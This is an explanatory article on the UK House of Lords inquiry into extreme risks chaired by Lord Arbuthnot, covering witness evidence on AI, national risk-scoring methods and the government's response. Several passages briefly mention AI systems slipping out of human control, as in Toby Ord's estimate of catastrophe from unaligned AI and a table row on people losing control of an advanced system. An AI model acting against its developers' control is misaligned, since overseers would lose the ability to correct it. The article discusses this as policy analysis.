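# Artificial intelligence and emerging technology in the Lords inquiry into extreme risks chaired by Lord Arbuthnot

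## The committee and the national risk assessment it examined

The Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning was a temporary committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament. From October 2020 to December 2021, it studied how the British government identifies, ranks and prepares for the worst emergencies the country might face. Artificial intelligence was one of its case studies, alongside biosecurity, infrastructure and the nuclear, oil and gas industries. Its final report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), is mostly about the government machinery that determined which dangers got a plan and a responsible minister.

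Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, a Conservative life peer, chaired the committee and later opened the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023). He declared that he chaired the UK advisory panel of the defence company Thales and advised the Electric Infrastructure Security Council, which works on protection against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses.

### How the inquiry came about

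The cosmologist Lord Rees of Ludlow proposed the inquiry. The Liaison Committee, which chooses subjects for the Lords' one-year inquiries, shortlisted his proposal in June 2020, according to the House of Lords' *Decisions Document* (2020), and questioned him on 13 July. In the transcript, the House of Lords' *Special inquiry committee proposals 2020-21* (2020), Lord Rees began with Covid-19. The government's 2017 risk register had estimated that a new virus could cause up to 100 deaths. He then listed other shocks that could spread through a connected society, including failure of the electricity grid, cyberattacks on the internet, biological accidents, bioterrorism and massive releases of radiation, but did not list AI.

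Lord Rees's argument was financial as well as scientific. He said that multiplying the likelihood of such an event by its consequences, as an insurer does to set a premium, gives a figure of billions or tens of billions of pounds, and that the country's actual spending was "peanuts in comparison". Earl Howe, a member of the Liaison Committee, advised him to avoid Covid-19, which plenty of other inquiries would cover. Lord Rees agreed, and said a one-year inquiry should concentrate on generic issues such as the Treasury's rules for weighing long-term investment. That early choice probably helps explain why the final report has many recommendations on governance and few on any particular danger.

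The Liaison Committee put two proposals to the House on 29 July, his and one for a national plan for sport and recreation, according to the proceedings of the House of Lords (2020). On 15 October the House appointed the committee for the inquiry and asked it to study how the country assesses and plans for "disruptive national hazards". The House of Lords' official notice, *Lords Committee to consider hazardous risks to the United Kingdom* (2020), gave flooding, heatwaves and global pandemics as examples.

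The committee's call for evidence used "hazard" in the field's narrow sense, for an emergency without malicious intent, and "threat" for one that somebody causes on purpose. Read strictly, the remit excluded attacks, but the members took evidence on bioterrorism and cyber security as well as floods. The distinction would have been hard to maintain for AI anyway, since the same system can fail by accident or be used by an attacker.

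Twelve peers sat on the committee, and several had a record on technology or on existential risk (risk to humanity's survival or long-term future). Lord Rees declared involvement in research at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, was a visiting researcher at the same centre and vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Lord Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017–18. His declared interests included consultancy for the law firm DLA Piper and an advisory seat at Airmic, an association of corporate risk managers, but no AI post. Lord Willetts, a former science minister, joined the board of the cyber security company Darktrace in April 2021, halfway through the inquiry, and was setting up a venture capital fund to invest in technologies including synthetic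 biology.

Lord Triesman was a visiting researcher at the Cambridge centre too. So three of the twelve members had ties to the same research centre, which also submitted written evidence and supplied a witness. The members declared these ties, and the committee needed expertise on such risks. Still, some members were sympathetic to the centre's way of thinking before the first hearing.

The committee received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses in 29 sessions between 25 November 2020 and 23 June 2021. It met remotely "almost throughout", Lord Clement-Jones recalled in the 2023 House of Lords debate. None of the twelve questions in the call for evidence named AI, but one asked which risks the government's criteria excluded, which gave specialists in newer dangers an obvious place to raise them.

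Ministers also let the members read the Official-Sensitive version of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), the classified document at the centre of the system. The members used it to check their conclusions and discussed possible changes privately with two successive ministers, but did not disclose its contents. The House of Lords report therefore does not show whether the classified assessment of the time included an AI risk.

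### What counted as an extreme risk

The committee found no agreed definition of extreme risks, so it wrote one. Its report defines them as high-impact events that would cause "widespread damage to many aspects of our society" and compromise the government's strategic objectives. Such events can be global, national or regional, and the harm may include deaths, lost value or serious damage to society.

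The definition classifies events by their consequences, regardless of likelihood, which suits dangers that have never happened and have no known frequency. Just before the definition, the members noted that extreme risks also include chronic ones, which build slowly and may change the global system permanently, and they gave antimicrobial resistance and the collapse of ice sheets as examples. The word "events" fits these risks less well, because it is hard to say when either becomes an event.

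### How a risk entered the National Security Risk Assessment

The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, oversaw the NSRA and renewed it every two years. The 2019 edition covered about 130 risks, domestic and international, malicious and accidental. Roger Hargreaves, the secretariat's director, told the committee that foreign governments regarded it as a "gold standard". In the House of Lords debate, Lord Arbuthnot said "we thought we were well prepared" and immediately recalled Hargreaves's phrase.

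Each government department first looked for risks in its own policy area, so the environment department looked for environmental risks. A department that found one then wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, which described a single bad version of the event, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. It consulted scientists, the intelligence community and industry, but the committee pointed out that the choice of scenario was ultimately a subjective judgement.

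That judgement mattered a great deal because officials scored the scenario, not the risk as a whole. They also discounted highly unlikely variations, according to HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020), the public version of the NSRA. Officials could therefore exclude the most extreme form of a danger, the form that students of existential risk care about, before scoring it.

The secretariat next convened independent experts to challenge the scenario and returned it to the department. The department filled in a template with scores from one to five for likelihood and impact, the capabilities needed for response and recovery, and a description of the uncertainty. Departmental chief scientific advisers reviewed the templates. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, other senior officials and committees of ministers then signed off the full set.

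For accidents and natural disasters, departments estimated likelihood from historical data, modelling and expert analysis. For attacks, officials combined the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets into one percentage. A risk of either kind, however severe, entered the NSRA only if it could plausibly occur within the next two years, and the published likelihoods were for a single year.

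Impact was a composite. Officials scored seven kinds of harm from zero to five (to human welfare, public behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations) and combined them into one figure. The public register gave indicative bands for each level, of which these are two:

| Impact level | Economic cost | Deaths in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| A | under £10 million | 1 to 8 |
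| B | £10 million to £100 million | 9 to 40 |
| C | £100 million to £1 billion | 41 to 200 |
| D | £1 billion to £10 billion | 201 to 1,000 |
| E | over £10 billion | over 1,000 |

Level E has no upper limit, so an event that killed 2,000 people and one that killed 200,000 would both be level E on the deaths indicator. Covid-19 had killed more than 140,000 people in the UK by the time the committee reported, a figure Lord Arbuthnot gave in the House of Lords' *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*.

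The sources differ on how much one point was worth. The committee, relying on private correspondence with the Cabinet Office, wrote that each extra point meant a tenfold increase in both likelihood and impact. In the public register, the economic bands do rise tenfold, but the bands for deaths rise about fivefold, and HM Government gave a factor of five for each likelihood column. The top likelihood score represents an event 10,000 times as probable as the bottom score if the steps are tenfold, but only 625 times as probable if they are fivefold. The classified and public charts may have used different scales, but neither document explains the difference.

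### Two risks of equal weight

An invented example shows what this kind of scoring does. The figures are illustrative and describe no real entry. Risk A has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a given year and would cost £50 million. Risk B has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would cost £50 billion. Expected harm is probability multiplied by cost:

- Risk A: 0.1 × £50 million = £5 million a year
- Risk B: 0.0001 × £50 billion = £5 million a year

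Risk A and Risk B warrant the same premium under Lord Rees's insurance reckoning, but they are far apart on the likelihood-impact matrix, the chart on which officials placed each risk by its two scores. Suppose a likelihood score of 5 means 1 in 10, and each point on either scale represents a factor of ten. Risk A then scores 5 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and Risk B scores 2 and 5, so they are three columns and three rows apart. Each column in the register covers only a fivefold range, so a thousandfold gap in likelihood would span more than four columns and put the two risks at opposite edges of the chart.

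The chart places both risks correctly. On tenfold scales, two risks carry equal expected harm when their scores add up to the same total, here seven, so equal pairs lie along the diagonals. But this comparison fails when a single level covers more than a tenfold range. If Risk B cost £5 trillion instead, its expected harm would be a hundred times greater and its economic impact would still be level E.

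### Who owned a risk

Under the lead government department rule, one department led the preparations for each risk in the NSRA, with help from others, and its Secretary of State was responsible for plans to prevent, reduce or respond to the risk. The secretariat, in what Hargreaves called a "refereeing role", could prompt and assist departments but had no power to formally audit their preparations or to interrogate their plans.

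The system relied on a single department to notice, describe, score and prepare for each risk. This is reasonable for floods, where responsibility is clear, but weaker for dangers that cut across several departments or fall between them. A general-purpose technology fits the arrangement especially badly because it changes many sectors at once, as steam and electricity did.

### Digital risks and AI in the 2020 register

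The public saw only the National Risk Register (NRR). The Cabinet Office published the *National Risk Register 2020* on 18 December 2020, two months after the House appointed the committee. Its matrix had 38 entries, most of them groups of related risks, with each group plotted at the average position of its risks. The government grouped them partly for ease of use and partly because some of the individual risks were too sensitive to show.

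Several entries concerned digital systems. Cyber attacks appeared on the matrix and had a long summary, which cited the WannaCry attack that disrupted the National Health Service in 2017 and more than 700 incidents handled by the National Cyber Security Centre in 2020. "System failures" covered the loss of telecommunications and banking systems as well as utilities. One example was the bank TSB, which moved five million customers to a new platform in April 2018 and left many struggling to use their accounts for weeks. Disinformation had a summary for the first time but no matrix entry under that name; the nearest was "undermining the democratic process". Severe space weather was also included, as a threat to satellites and the navigation and timing signals they provide.

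None of the 38 entries in the 2020 National Risk Register was an AI risk. AI appears in the chapter on risk assessment, under long-term trends, whose likelihood and impact the government expressly did not assess. The passage pairs AI with quantum technologies and predicts changes in how the economy functions and how people work. HM Government wrote that much of this change "may be beneficial", but that people should stay aware of it and work through what it would mean for them and for businesses. The warning about malicious actors in the preceding paragraph is about cyber security. For more on AI, the register referred readers to the Government Technology Innovation Strategy. Witnesses criticised the register's treatment of AI, and the government has since changed it. HM Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has an entry on "technology and AI".

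## What witnesses told the committee about artificial intelligence

On 13 January 2021, less than a month after the government published a risk register with no AI entry, the committee heard from four witnesses by video in a session on technology. Stephen Cave directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge, which works on the ethics and social effects of AI. Simon Beard was a senior research associate at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Caroline Gorski ran R2 Data Labs, the data analytics arm of the engine maker Rolls-Royce, and John Thornhill was innovation editor of the Financial Times.

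The House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) opens with a discussion of dependence on technology in general. Thornhill thought the worst surprises would come from combinations, such as swarms of drones with facial recognition, or hostilities around Taiwan that stopped the supply of silicon chips. Lord Arbuthnot asked whether the government was adequately prepared for cyberattacks, and Thornhill answered that he had "absolutely no idea". Beard warned the members not to think only of attackers, because natural disasters, accidents and ordinary bugs also make digital systems fail. Cave then raised AI, saying that operators who use it to automate healthcare or the energy grid may make those systems more complex, more opaque and harder to oversee.

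### Cave's case against a list of separate events

Lord O'Shaughnessy asked which technological risks the national assessment failed to account for. Cave's answer was mostly about the form of the list, and he came back to it twice before the session ended. It comes down to four claims:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology and not a single, distinct risk like a flood, so it will affect many risks at once.
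2. The government's assessment singles out two distinct digital dangers, cyberattacks and disinformation, and so leaves out most of these effects.
3. The same list mixes outcomes, such as civil unrest, with causes, such as cyberattacks, which obscures how causes combine to produce an outcome.
4. Officials should instead start from a small number of outcomes the country wants to avoid, and ask what makes each of them likelier.

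Cave imagined a parliamentary committee 200 years earlier considering the risks of the steam engine. Its members might have made policy to stop engines exploding and to keep people's hands out of the gears. They would have missed the industrialisation of warfare, rapid urbanisation, a new working class, and the rise of communism and fascism. The comparison is a good one, and Lord O'Shaughnessy said he loved it. It shows that a list of engine accidents would have been too narrow, but not clearly that a list of outcomes would have done much better. A committee in 1821 that started from "civil unrest" might well have thought of steam-powered mills, since the Luddites had been smashing textile machines a few years before, but it would hardly have foreseen fascism.

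Cave's complaint that the list mixes causes with outcomes is easier to accept. A flood is a bad outcome in itself, but an attack on transport does not necessarily cause disruption or deaths. Cave called the list "more like apples and tractors and malicious cyberattacks". If hackers shut down the electricity grid, the event belongs under both "cyber attacks" and "system failures", and planners cannot tell from either score how far the two overlap.

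Cave used the mob attack on the US Capitol the week before as his example of causes that combine. Online disinformation had fuelled the movement behind the attack. He asked the members to imagine the same movement after driverless lorries had replaced a few million truck drivers and wiped out the roadside diner jobs that depended on them. Someone who assessed only disinformation, or only unemployment, would underestimate the unrest.

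Avin, Sundaram and colleagues at Beard's centre took a similar view in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, calling it "dangerously simplistic" to concentrate on individual hazards. They proposed analysing an extreme risk by identifying the critical system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure, and the reasons people do not prevent or contain it. For a power grid under AI control, these might be the grid itself, the same faulty software running at every site, and staff who no longer know how to operate the grid by hand. They also wanted assessors to ask whether competition or conflicting incentives made someone more likely to deploy an unsafe technology. The Cambridge repository holds the same submission under the title *Submission of Evidence to The House of Lords Select Committee* and credits only Whittlestone and Hobson, two of its five authors.

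### Short horizons, secrecy and speed

Beard traced the weaknesses of the NSRA to its background in security work. It covered only the immediate future, although technological risks may need action now even if they take years to reach their full extent. It treated risks as events that arrive from outside. It gave a lot of attention to attacks, a reasonable amount to accidents, and very little to systemic risks, which spread through connected systems. Because the document was classified, nobody could give it the scrutiny or peer review that Beard expected for academic work on risk.

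Beard gave the example of military equipment. Researchers had found that the Ministry of Defence assessed the risks of new technologies when it bought them, but only under current conditions. It did not consider how the equipment would interact with the technologies of 10, 20 or 30 years later, when it might still be in service.

Sam Hilton made a similar criticism in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* after twelve interviews with civil servants. He found that the NSRA did too little to explore emerging risks and risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The interviews add evidence from inside government, but Hilton was also an affiliate of Beard's centre, so his view is not fully independent of Beard's.

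Beard said later in the session that trained forecasters can predict well about 12 months ahead, but that there is no real evidence that any individual does better than anyone else beyond that. If so, extending the NSRA from two years to twenty would fill it with likelihood scores that nobody could defend. Beard proposed horizon-scanning, in which people with very different knowledge share what they know and reach common judgements through a structured process. Beard wanted that process to be transparent, so that anyone the organisers had wrongly left out could see it and object. Horizon-scanning can help a government choose priorities, but it does not produce the single probability that the NSRA's template required.

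One way around the problem is to record a risk's velocity, meaning how fast it could change from unlikely to likely, as well as how likely it is now. A programme on digital identity systems at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, raised this idea in its submission (listed as RSK0058 in the House of Lords report). Suppose officials give a volcanic eruption and a new kind of automated fraud the same low likelihood score. The chance of the eruption will be much the same in two years, when they next renew the assessment, but the fraud depends on software that improves every few months and could become common before then. The likelihood-impact matrix does not show this difference. A velocity score would show it without requiring anyone to forecast the year in which the fraud becomes common, though somebody would still have to judge how fast the software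 was improving.

### Disinformation and cyberattack

Thornhill was the only witness on 13 January to name a particular AI model. He had spent some of 2020 playing with GPT-3, a text generator made by OpenAI, and found its ability to produce plausible writing "quite phenomenal". Nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he worried that such systems would greatly multiply disinformation. He had just repeated a comparison between Donald Trump and a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a website with so much traffic that it stops working. Trump's 57,000 tweets as president, Thornhill said, had absorbed attention that other issues needed. A machine that writes plausible text lets anyone cause that sort of flooding with little effort.

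Lord Rees asked whether there would be an arms race between cyberattackers and defenders, both aided by AI, and whether widespread expertise in AI would make attacks worse. Beard replied that the race had been under way for 30 or 40 years, with each side using current technology, including AI. Beard added that the target was shifting to people, who are often the weakest point in cybersecurity, as AI got better at deceiving them and at finding out things they thought nobody knew. The answer is useful on method, but it doesn't address whether attackers or defenders gain more, the part of the question that matters most for a national assessment.

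On 26 May 2021, the committee heard from three novelists. Lord Arbuthnot explained that members were worried about policymakers' lack of imagination. According to the House of Lords' *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) of that day, one of the novelists, Robert Harris, described Wall Street's "flash crash" of 2010, which happened while he was writing *The Fear Index*, a novel about AI and finance. The crash did no lasting damage, but Harris took it as a warning of how alarmingly a system with so many transactions could get out of control.

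The science fiction writer Adrian Tchaikovsky worried about deepfakes, AI-made videos that leave people unable to trust their own eyes. He also worried that people would use police robots to do terrible things and then claim that the robot had gone wrong, not that the robots would "rise up and take over the world".

### Rolls-Royce and the meaning of trust

Unlike the rest of the panel, Gorski came from a company, Rolls-Royce, that already used AI where failure could kill. It had used AI since about 1999 to monitor aircraft engines in near-real time. In December 2020 it published the Aletheia Framework, a toolkit, free for anyone to use, for checking that an AI system is ethical and trustworthy.

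The framework began when Rolls-Royce wanted robots to inspect engine components and needed to trust their results at least as much as a human inspector's. Its core is a set of five checks, written in technical language. The principle is to test an algorithm's answer against something known independently of it. Gorski illustrated this with the example of someone choosing an energy supplier, who works out what they paid last year and then sees whether the figure on the comparison website matches.

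Gorski went on to separate three qualities that discussions of AI ethics tend to run together:

- Fairness means that an algorithm's results do not reinforce existing prejudice.
- Trustworthiness means that developers can give assurances that the algorithm will behave as they expect throughout its life. They control what goes in, know what should come out, and watch for "algorithmic drift", in which a self-learning system changes until its outputs are no longer the expected ones.
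- Safety concerns harm to people or the planet. Gorski included psychological, political and economic harm, so that the question should apply "to YouTube as it is to Tesla".

She said people talked mostly about fairness. An AI can also be trustworthy and "reliably nefarious", doing appalling things exactly as its programmers intended. This distinction is useful for assessing national risks, because a developer's assurance that a system works as designed does not rule out harm from the design.

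Checking an AI's answer independently is easy when a human can look at the same turbine blade, but much harder when no person can readily check the AI's work or when the harm falls on society and not on the user. The evidence for the framework also came from Gorski herself. She said that almost everyone who reviewed it had never seen anything like it, but Rolls-Royce chose the reviewers. Baroness McGregor-Smith, who had read it the day before, found it "long and complicated", and Gorski agreed that it would need significant work before the public could use it.

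### How much of the evidence concerned loss of control

Nobody on the committee asked on 13 January whether people might lose control of an advanced AI system. Thornhill came closest to the subject, in an answer about journalism. He said that experts were far from unanimous on the existential risks of AI. He put Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned of those risks, at one end of the spectrum and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, at the other. No member followed this up. The algorithmic drift that Gorski described also involves a system departing from its developers' intentions, but she meant a fault that engineers can monitor.

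The rest of the session's evidence on AI was about misuse (disinformation, cyberattack, drones), dependence (opaque systems in hospitals and power grids) and social disruption (lost jobs, fragile public trust). This is surprising for an inquiry into extreme risks, especially as several members were interested in existential risk. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords in 2023 that he had joined the committee hoping to grapple with "extreme and existential risks", particularly those from technologies such as AI.

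Part of the explanation may be that the witnesses were trying to calm fears about AI. Cave's centre and the BBC had asked about 1,000 people how they would describe AI to a friend. About 40 per cent gave a fairly accurate answer, about 25 per cent mentioned robots, and about 12 per cent said something emotional, such as "scary robots". Cave told the committee that contemporary AI was much closer to "big data" than to the Terminator. That was fair of AI in 2021, and he was right that needless fear also does harm, but the argument about loss of control was always about later, more capable systems. Beard compared educating people about AI with teaching quantum mechanics in 1930, when the science was still unsettled, and that uncertainty is a reason to keep an open mind about AI's dangers too.

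The committee received a written case for taking loss of control of AI seriously. In *Three lines of defence*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, and from nuclear war and climate change at 1 in 1,000 each. His total for all causes was 1 in 6, so AI made up more than half of it. Ord called these rough personal estimates and said other experts would differ. There is no record of past catastrophes to check them against, and a reader could reasonably divide the AI figure by ten, though it would still be ten times his figure for nuclear war.

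An AI risk of 1 in 10 over a century could not easily pass the NSRA's two-year test. Spread evenly, it is about 1 in 1,000 a year. But if the danger begins only once somebody builds a far more capable system, nearly all of the probability falls in later years, and an official in 2021 could leave the risk out without breaking any rule.

Ord also asked for six experts to track progress in AI (at £570,000 a year), computing power for academics who work on AI safety, and a British commitment to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Avin and colleagues likewise urged the UK to take an early lead on arms control for military AI, especially where it involves nuclear forces. They defined extreme risks to include human extinction, but on AI they wrote about misuse, weapons and governance, and did not discuss loss of control separately.

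### Who would own a risk that belongs to every department

Lord Mair closed the January session by asking each witness for one recommendation. Gorski wanted more voices in the conversation about the ethics and risks of AI. Beard wanted engineers to treat safety and ethics as an ordinary part of building AI, just as his father, who built bridges, never felt the need to call them "non-collapsing bridges". Thornhill wanted national resilience exercises like Sweden's, but with ordinary people such as farmers, teachers, healthcare workers and users of the parenting website Mumsnet taking part alongside agencies and companies. Cave again asked the government to separate causes from outcomes, the only one of the four recommendations that would have changed how officials assess risk.

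Under his proposal, part of the assessment might look like the table below. The outcomes are Cave's and the causes come from the oral evidence, but the departments are illustrative.

| Outcome to avoid | How AI could make it likelier | Departments involved |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of critical infrastructure | opaque automated systems; AI-aided cyberattack | Business and Energy, Defence, Cabinet Office |
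| Civil unrest | unemployment from automation; disinformation | Home Office, Work and Pensions, Digital |
| Failure of the democratic process | machine-written text; deepfakes | Cabinet Office, Digital |

This covers much that the 2020 register left out. Automation and disinformation appear together under civil unrest, as Cave wanted, and officials can add a new cause without having to list a new risk.

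It could also hide AI altogether. Suppose there are five outcomes, each with a 1 in 500 chance of happening in a given year, and AI makes each of them 50% more likely. On a matrix whose columns each cover a fivefold range, most of the five would probably stay in the same column. Yet AI would have added about 1 in 200 to the yearly chance of a disaster, which is more than any one of the five originally contributed. Somebody has to add up the effects of AI across all the outcomes, so the "matrix-like approach" Cave asked for would need totals for each technology as well as for each outcome.

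Loss of control fits Cave's approach less well. He wanted officials to stop treating particular uses of technology as risks in themselves, but in Ord's scenario the danger is the technology's behaviour. Officials could add an outcome such as "humans permanently lose control of advanced AI" to the list, but a method that starts from familiar outcomes gives them little reason to think of it.

Cave accepted that giving each risk to one department was sensible, but feared that it encouraged departments to work in isolation. He wanted all of them to advise on every outcome, and thought the Cabinet Office's oversight was already strong enough because the problem was largely co-ordination. His reliance on that oversight is the weakest part of his proposal, since the Cabinet Office had no power to audit departments. The Home Office might be responsible for civil unrest but have no say over how companies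 automate jobs or release text generators, and a department with power over AI companies would not be responsible for the unrest.

Ord started from accountability. He proposed an AI risk unit of three officials in the business department, and a new deputy national security adviser who would hold every department to account for its extreme risks. His plan still split AI among at least three of its eight departmental units, since the defence unit would handle AI in weapons and nuclear command and a research unit would fund work on AI safety.

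Ord and two colleagues later restated the plan in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, with a chief risk officer in place of the deputy adviser. This officer would assign each risk to a minister and demand a plan, but would not own any risk. That supplies the authority missing from Cave's scheme, and the two proposals are compatible. Departments could describe how AI contributes to each outcome, while the officer made one minister answerable for AI's total contribution. The officer would still need to find a minister with enough power over AI to make the job meaningful.

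## The government's reply and later UK policy on AI risk

Ministers replied on 17 March 2022, fifteen weeks after the committee reported. The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) goes through thirty recommendations and does not mention AI.

The government accepted nine of the recommendations outright. It agreed "with the principle" of another eighteen, often adding that work was already under way, and left one, a new name for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, to a separate review. Peers later repeated that the government had accepted all but two, which overstates its agreement. Lord Berkeley, who had not sat on the committee, told the House in 2023 that to him the reply meant "we'll talk about it a bit more and not do a great deal".

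Ministers refused two narrow requests. They would not pay volunteers who missed work to help in an emergency, and they would not require operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for keeping their services running. The second refusal is relevant to digital risk because the plans would have shown how a power or telecoms company expected to cope when its systems failed. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that the lack of such a duty could be "the Achilles heel of our risk planning".

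### A longer window for some risks

The House of Lords committee had asked for a five-year window in the NSRA, with a 15-year assessment for chronic, unlikely and very serious risks. The Cabinet Office said it would assess risks over periods of up to five years "where appropriate" and update the assessment continuously. It made an exception for malicious risks, because uncertainty about them became "unacceptably high" beyond two years. It would use a separate method for chronic risks. Ministers did not respond to the proposal for a 15-year assessment.

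There is a reasonable case for the exception. Attackers change their plans, and any figure for what a terrorist group would do in 2027 would have been close to a guess. But the rule sorts dangers by cause, and AI can play a part in every kind of cause. Ministers did not sort AI risks themselves. Applied to dangers like those the witnesses described, their categories come out roughly like this:

| Danger | Category | Window |
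|---|---|---|
| AI-aided cyberattack on hospitals | malicious | usually two years |
| Faulty software shuts down an automated power grid | accidental | up to five years |
| Automation gradually removes jobs and skills | chronic | separate method |
| People lose control of an advanced AI system | unclear | unclear |

The risk in the last row is hard to classify. A system that acts against its developers' wishes may have no human attacker behind it, and the harm might build over decades or happen in a weekend. In 2022 officials also had no record of past failures from which to estimate how often they would occur. An official could therefore defend putting the risk in any of the three categories, or leaving it out.

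The Cabinet Office also agreed to describe more than one scenario for a risk if the extra scenario reduced uncertainty and involved different impacts and a different response. This could have mattered more for AI than the longer window, because a single reasonable worst-case scenario leaves out the most extreme form of a danger. A scenario about loss of control over AI would easily meet the requirement for different impacts and a different response, but it would be hard to show that it reduced uncertainty, because describing such an event does little to settle how likely it is.

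The committee had taken up something close to Cave's proposal and asked for an assessment built around the consequences that different risks have in common. Ministers answered that they already had one. Officials reviewed the impacts of every risk in the NSRA and drew up planning assumptions as a benchmark for general resilience. The weakness of these assumptions is that they are based only on listed risks. For example, if the longest power cut in any listed scenario lasted a week, planners would have no reason to prepare for one lasting a month, even if an unlisted risk could cause it.

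### The independent Office, foresight and biosecurity

The committee's largest structural proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, outside the ministries and led by a Government Chief Risk Officer. It would have audited departments and published its own analysis of how prepared the country was. The Cabinet Office promised "further consideration" after the Covid-19 inquiry and an internal review of crisis capabilities, but worried that a new body might weaken the accountability of those already responsible for each risk. That concern is partly justified, but under the existing system nobody outside a department could formally check its preparations, and a department cannot usefully be held accountable for a risk it has never noticed.

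The government's reply came closest to addressing AI in its plans for foresight. The Government Office for Science would study how long-term trends such as ageing, climate change and the use of digital technology might interact with risks already in the NSRA or create new ones. A new team in the same office would gather information on emerging technology. Both plans fit what witnesses had said about a general-purpose technology, but neither made a minister responsible for acting on the findings.

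Ministers fully accepted the recommendation to renew the Biological Security Strategy and promised to take account of "rapid advances in science and technology". They said the new strategy would appear in 2022, but it came out in 2023. The Cabinet Office traced the renewal to the Integrated Review, the 2021 review of security and foreign policy, so the committee was reinforcing a promise the government had already made.

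### The Lords debate of 12 January 2023

By the time the House debated the report, the government had published its Resilience Framework, a plan for the period to 2030. Lord Arbuthnot called it "a good start". AI played a small part in the debate, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2023), a website that republishes the official record.

Lord Arbuthnot said that technological advances had been a great boon, but that people now relied on the internet and the power supply, and that attackers could misuse tools earlier generations never had. He did not mention AI in these remarks. His main example was a solar storm like the Carrington Event of 1859, which could bring down the electricity grid, then the water pumps, then the mobile phone masts.

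Lord Arbuthnot also complained that the government had changed its estimate for such a storm from one in 100 years to one in 200, because none had occurred for more than a century. He was right to be suspicious, because even if storms of that size strike once a century on average, the chance of having none in 150 years is about one in five (0.99 to the power of 150 is 0.22). Their absence is therefore weak evidence that they are rarer. The historical record is an even weaker guide to a danger that has never occurred, especially when the technology behind it is changing. He preferred to ask whether the country would want to be able to survive such an event.

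Lord Rees said the country was "in denial about a whole raft of newly emergent mega-threats". He listed engineered viruses, massive cyberattacks, cascading failures of infrastructure and accidental nuclear war. Neither this list nor his original proposal for the inquiry included AI. He thought two years was far too short a window for threats that grow every year, and wanted the government to plan "maybe 20 years ahead".

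Only Lord Clement-Jones treated AI as a long-term danger in its own right. He said the country was planning inadequately for generational risks such as climate change and artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Lord Mair, an engineer, said AI could help engineers to spot ageing bridges and dams before they failed, when combined with sensors, drones and satellites.

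Baroness Neville-Rolfe, a Cabinet Office minister, replied for the government in a speech reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). She said officials were working on resilience to "chronic risks and vulnerabilities", and gave climate change and AI as examples. She said such risks pose continuous challenges and need a different response from floods or terrorism. This was all that ministers said about AI as a danger in two formal replies to the committee. Her own list of worries included Russia, Taiwan, the electricity system and a failure of the Gulf Stream, but not AI.

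She said of the independent Office that the government had "not chosen to establish a new body". Parliament's existing committees would hold departments to account, helped by an annual statement on resilience, and the government had appointed a head of resilience. When a peer interrupted to ask whether the NSRA would ever extend beyond five years, she agreed that five years was the main focus and offered to discuss it later.

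The debate is also the best evidence on who deserves credit for these reforms. Lord Browne said that Oliver Dowden, the senior minister at the Cabinet Office, had acknowledged in a letter to all peers that the Resilience Framework built on the committee's work. Baroness Neville-Rolfe said the committee's recommendations had informed changes to the NSRA, as had a 2021 review by the Royal Academy of Engineering. In 2022 the Cabinet Office had claimed that it had already identified many of the improvements itself. Lord Robertson, a committee member and former defence secretary, did not believe this, because two successive ministers and their officials had given evidence without conveying much urgency. The committee therefore probably sped up reform of the government's general system for assessing and preparing for risks, though nobody in the debate credited it with the decision to call AI a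 chronic risk.

### Lord Arbuthnot on AI since the debate

Lord Arbuthnot has said little about AI in Parliament since then, and even less about its extreme risks. Parallel Parliament's *6 Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation* collects his contributions on technology from September 2023 to January 2025. In one, he said other peers had persuaded him to back an amendment protecting copyright holders from AI developers. In another, he asked why the government wanted a separate bill for faked audio when it was already legislating on video deepfakes.

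Lord Arbuthnot's most substantial speeches concern ordinary software. He has campaigned for the sub-postmasters whom the Post Office wrongly pursued on evidence from its Horizon accounting system, and he wants to end the legal presumption that computers work correctly. He said in one speech that nobody "really fully understands exactly what programs will do". He later told the House that programmers can exhaustively test only the smallest programs, perhaps up to 100 lines of code, while Horizon had millions.

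That argument applies more strongly to AI models, because developers train them on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line. But he was discussing evidence in court and did not extend the argument to national risk. In December 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 3 Debates between Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom and Lord Clement-Jones*, he proposed that companies receiving customer data should have to publish regular statements on their cyber resilience. He said a voluntary code let organisations prioritise other things. Critics of Britain's AI policy later made much the same argument about AI companies.

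### The AI Security Institute

In 2023 the government hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the institute as the world's first state-sponsored organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI in the public interest. Its staff test new models for harmful capabilities before and after release. The briefing does not mention the Lords inquiry, and the institute seems to have followed the inquiry without resulting from it.

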